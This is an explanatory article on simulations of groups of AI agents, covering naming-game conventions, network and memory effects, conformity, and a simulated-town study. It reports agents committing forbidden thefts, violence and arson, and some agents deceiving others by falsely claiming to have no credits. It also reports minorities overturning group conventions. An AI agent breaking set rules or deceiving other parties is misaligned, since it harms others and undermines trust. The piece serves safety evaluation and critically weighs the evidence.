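This equation is a coarse-graining, and solving it takes no longer for a million agents than for a thousand. It also provides a partial shortcut, because the researchers can check mathematically whether agreement on a word would survive a small disturbance. If agreement on either word would survive, they still have to follow the equation through time to see which word a group agrees on.

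### Who meets whom, and how much they remember

The equation assumes that any agent can meet any other. Passaro and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, used the recorded probabilities to simulate groups of 1,000 to 100,000 agents with different networks of contacts. In 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair for which the agents always agreed, the same word won most runs on every network.

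One exception was GPT-4o when choosing between "she" and "he". When everyone could meet everyone, the agents settled on "she" in 95 per cent of runs with 1,000 agents and in every run with larger groups. When each agent had only four fixed contacts, they settled on "he" in 71 per cent of runs with 1,000 agents and in every run with 100,000. The agents were the same in both cases, so choosing the members did not by itself determine what the group would do, and a designer also has to specify their contacts.

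The network also affects how easily a committed minority can overturn a convention. On the most uneven network, the minority typically had to make up 3 per cent of the group if its members had the most contacts, 16 per cent if the researchers placed them at random, and 35 per cent if they had the fewest. For most models, conventions were easier to overturn in groups on networks than in groups where everyone could meet, so testing a system without its real network could make it look safer than it is.

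In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026) varied the network and the agents' memory independently. They ran 432 simulations of 16 Gemini 2.0 Flash agents, each with three contacts and ten letters to choose from. In the networks they call centralised, agents formed tighter clusters or were separated by longer chains of contacts. The table gives the average number of games before a group settled and the share of successful games at the end.

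| Network | Memory | Games before settling | Successful games at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decentralised | 2 games | 419 | 99.6% |
| Decentralised | 10 games | 615 | 85.2% |
| Centralised | 2 games | 926 | 94.2% |
| Centralised | 10 games | 190 | 89.1% |

Longer memory made decentralised groups settle more slowly but centralised ones almost five times as fast. Groups could settle without everyone agreeing, and different clusters often kept different letters. A designer would therefore need to know the network to choose the best memory length. One who wanted a single shared convention would do best with a short memory and a decentralised network, while one who wanted to preserve several opinions might choose a long memory and a centralised network.

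Mehdizadeh and Hilbert tested whether the findings applied to other models by giving those models 240 memories taken from the simulations. Claude Haiku 4.5 made the same choice as Gemini about 95 per cent of the time. This is good evidence that the two models make similar individual choices, but it does not show that groups of Claude agents would behave the same way, because small differences after particular histories were enough to decide the outcome in the Q and M game.

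Group size can matter for opinions as well as names. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) measured how strongly agents followed the majority in groups of 20 to 500. In larger groups, the majority's pull was about the same or slightly stronger, while the agents' own bias tended to be weaker. A group of 500 may therefore be at least as easy to draw into a bad consensus as a tested group of 50.

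### Ten agents in a simulated town

Agents outside the laboratory have many more options than a choice between two letters. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) placed ten agents in a simulated town for 15 days and gave them over 120 tools and access to live news. The agents could vote on laws, trade credits and write blogs, and they died if they ran out of energy. The rules prohibited theft, violence and arson, but the agents had tools for all three.

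Four towns each used a different model, and a fifth used all four. The agents' roles, rules and starting resources were the same in every town. The crime totals in the table come from *Emergence World*, a post by Emergence AI, the company that ran the study. The other figures come from the company's paper.

| Model | Crimes in its own town | Agents alive at the end | Violations per 100 actions, own town | Violations per 100 actions, mixed town |
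|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 | 5.3 | 4.2 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0 | 4.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

Three agents survived in the mixed town. Grok changed the most there, with a rate of violations about 90% lower than in the Grok town. Akkil and colleagues suggest that better-behaved neighbours restrained it. But the Grok town lasted only four days, and Grok had only three of the ten roles in the mixed town, so the time span and the roles may explain part of the difference.

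The post says that Claude agents "adopted coercive tactics like intimidation and theft" when mixed with other models, but the paper reports only one punch and two thefts in 8,168 actions. All three were by the same agent, whose role was to take risks that others avoided. The researchers also confirmed 18 cases of deception in the Claude-only town, mostly by agents who begged for credits by falsely claiming to have none.

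The instructions also encouraged some of the conflict. They told agents that they could gain influence by punching others, while warning that violence was a crime. The "conflict mediator" was supposed to stir up disagreement, including through physical confrontations. The crime totals are therefore a poor guide to how the models would behave elsewhere, although the instructions don't explain the differences between models, which all received the same ones.

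There are other reasons for caution. Emergence AI builds agent systems for businesses, and Verdict reports that its chief executive used the results to argue for the kind of safety layer the company favours. The company ran each set-up several times and says the general pattern was consistent, but it reports figures from only one run of each and makes no statistical claims. Its post reports 352 crimes in the mixed town, but the paper's breakdown by agent shows 237.

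### What to simulate after testing each agent

Developers can guarantee some things about a group of agents without simulating it. Akkil and colleagues recommend software that blocks a forbidden action whatever an agent decides. If this software stops every agent from calling a tool for arson, the group can't use that tool to burn down a building, though the agents might find another way to do damage.

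Answering most other questions about the group requires running it, because its members create the situations they then respond to. In the naming game, researchers could test an agent with each of the 1,024 possible memories, but they still had to simulate the group, or solve an equation for it, to find out which memories would become common. An agent in the simulated town draws on a diary, relationships and days of conversations. Nobody could test it with every possible history, so tests of single agents cover only the histories someone thought to try.

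A developer therefore needs to simulate the group with the size, contacts, memory and mix of models that it will have in use. Some runs should include hostile agents, placed where they have the most contacts. The developer also needs to test changes to the instructions on the whole group. Rewording the naming game did not stop groups from developing favourites, but neither that test nor the town simulations measured how giving members different goals affects a group.
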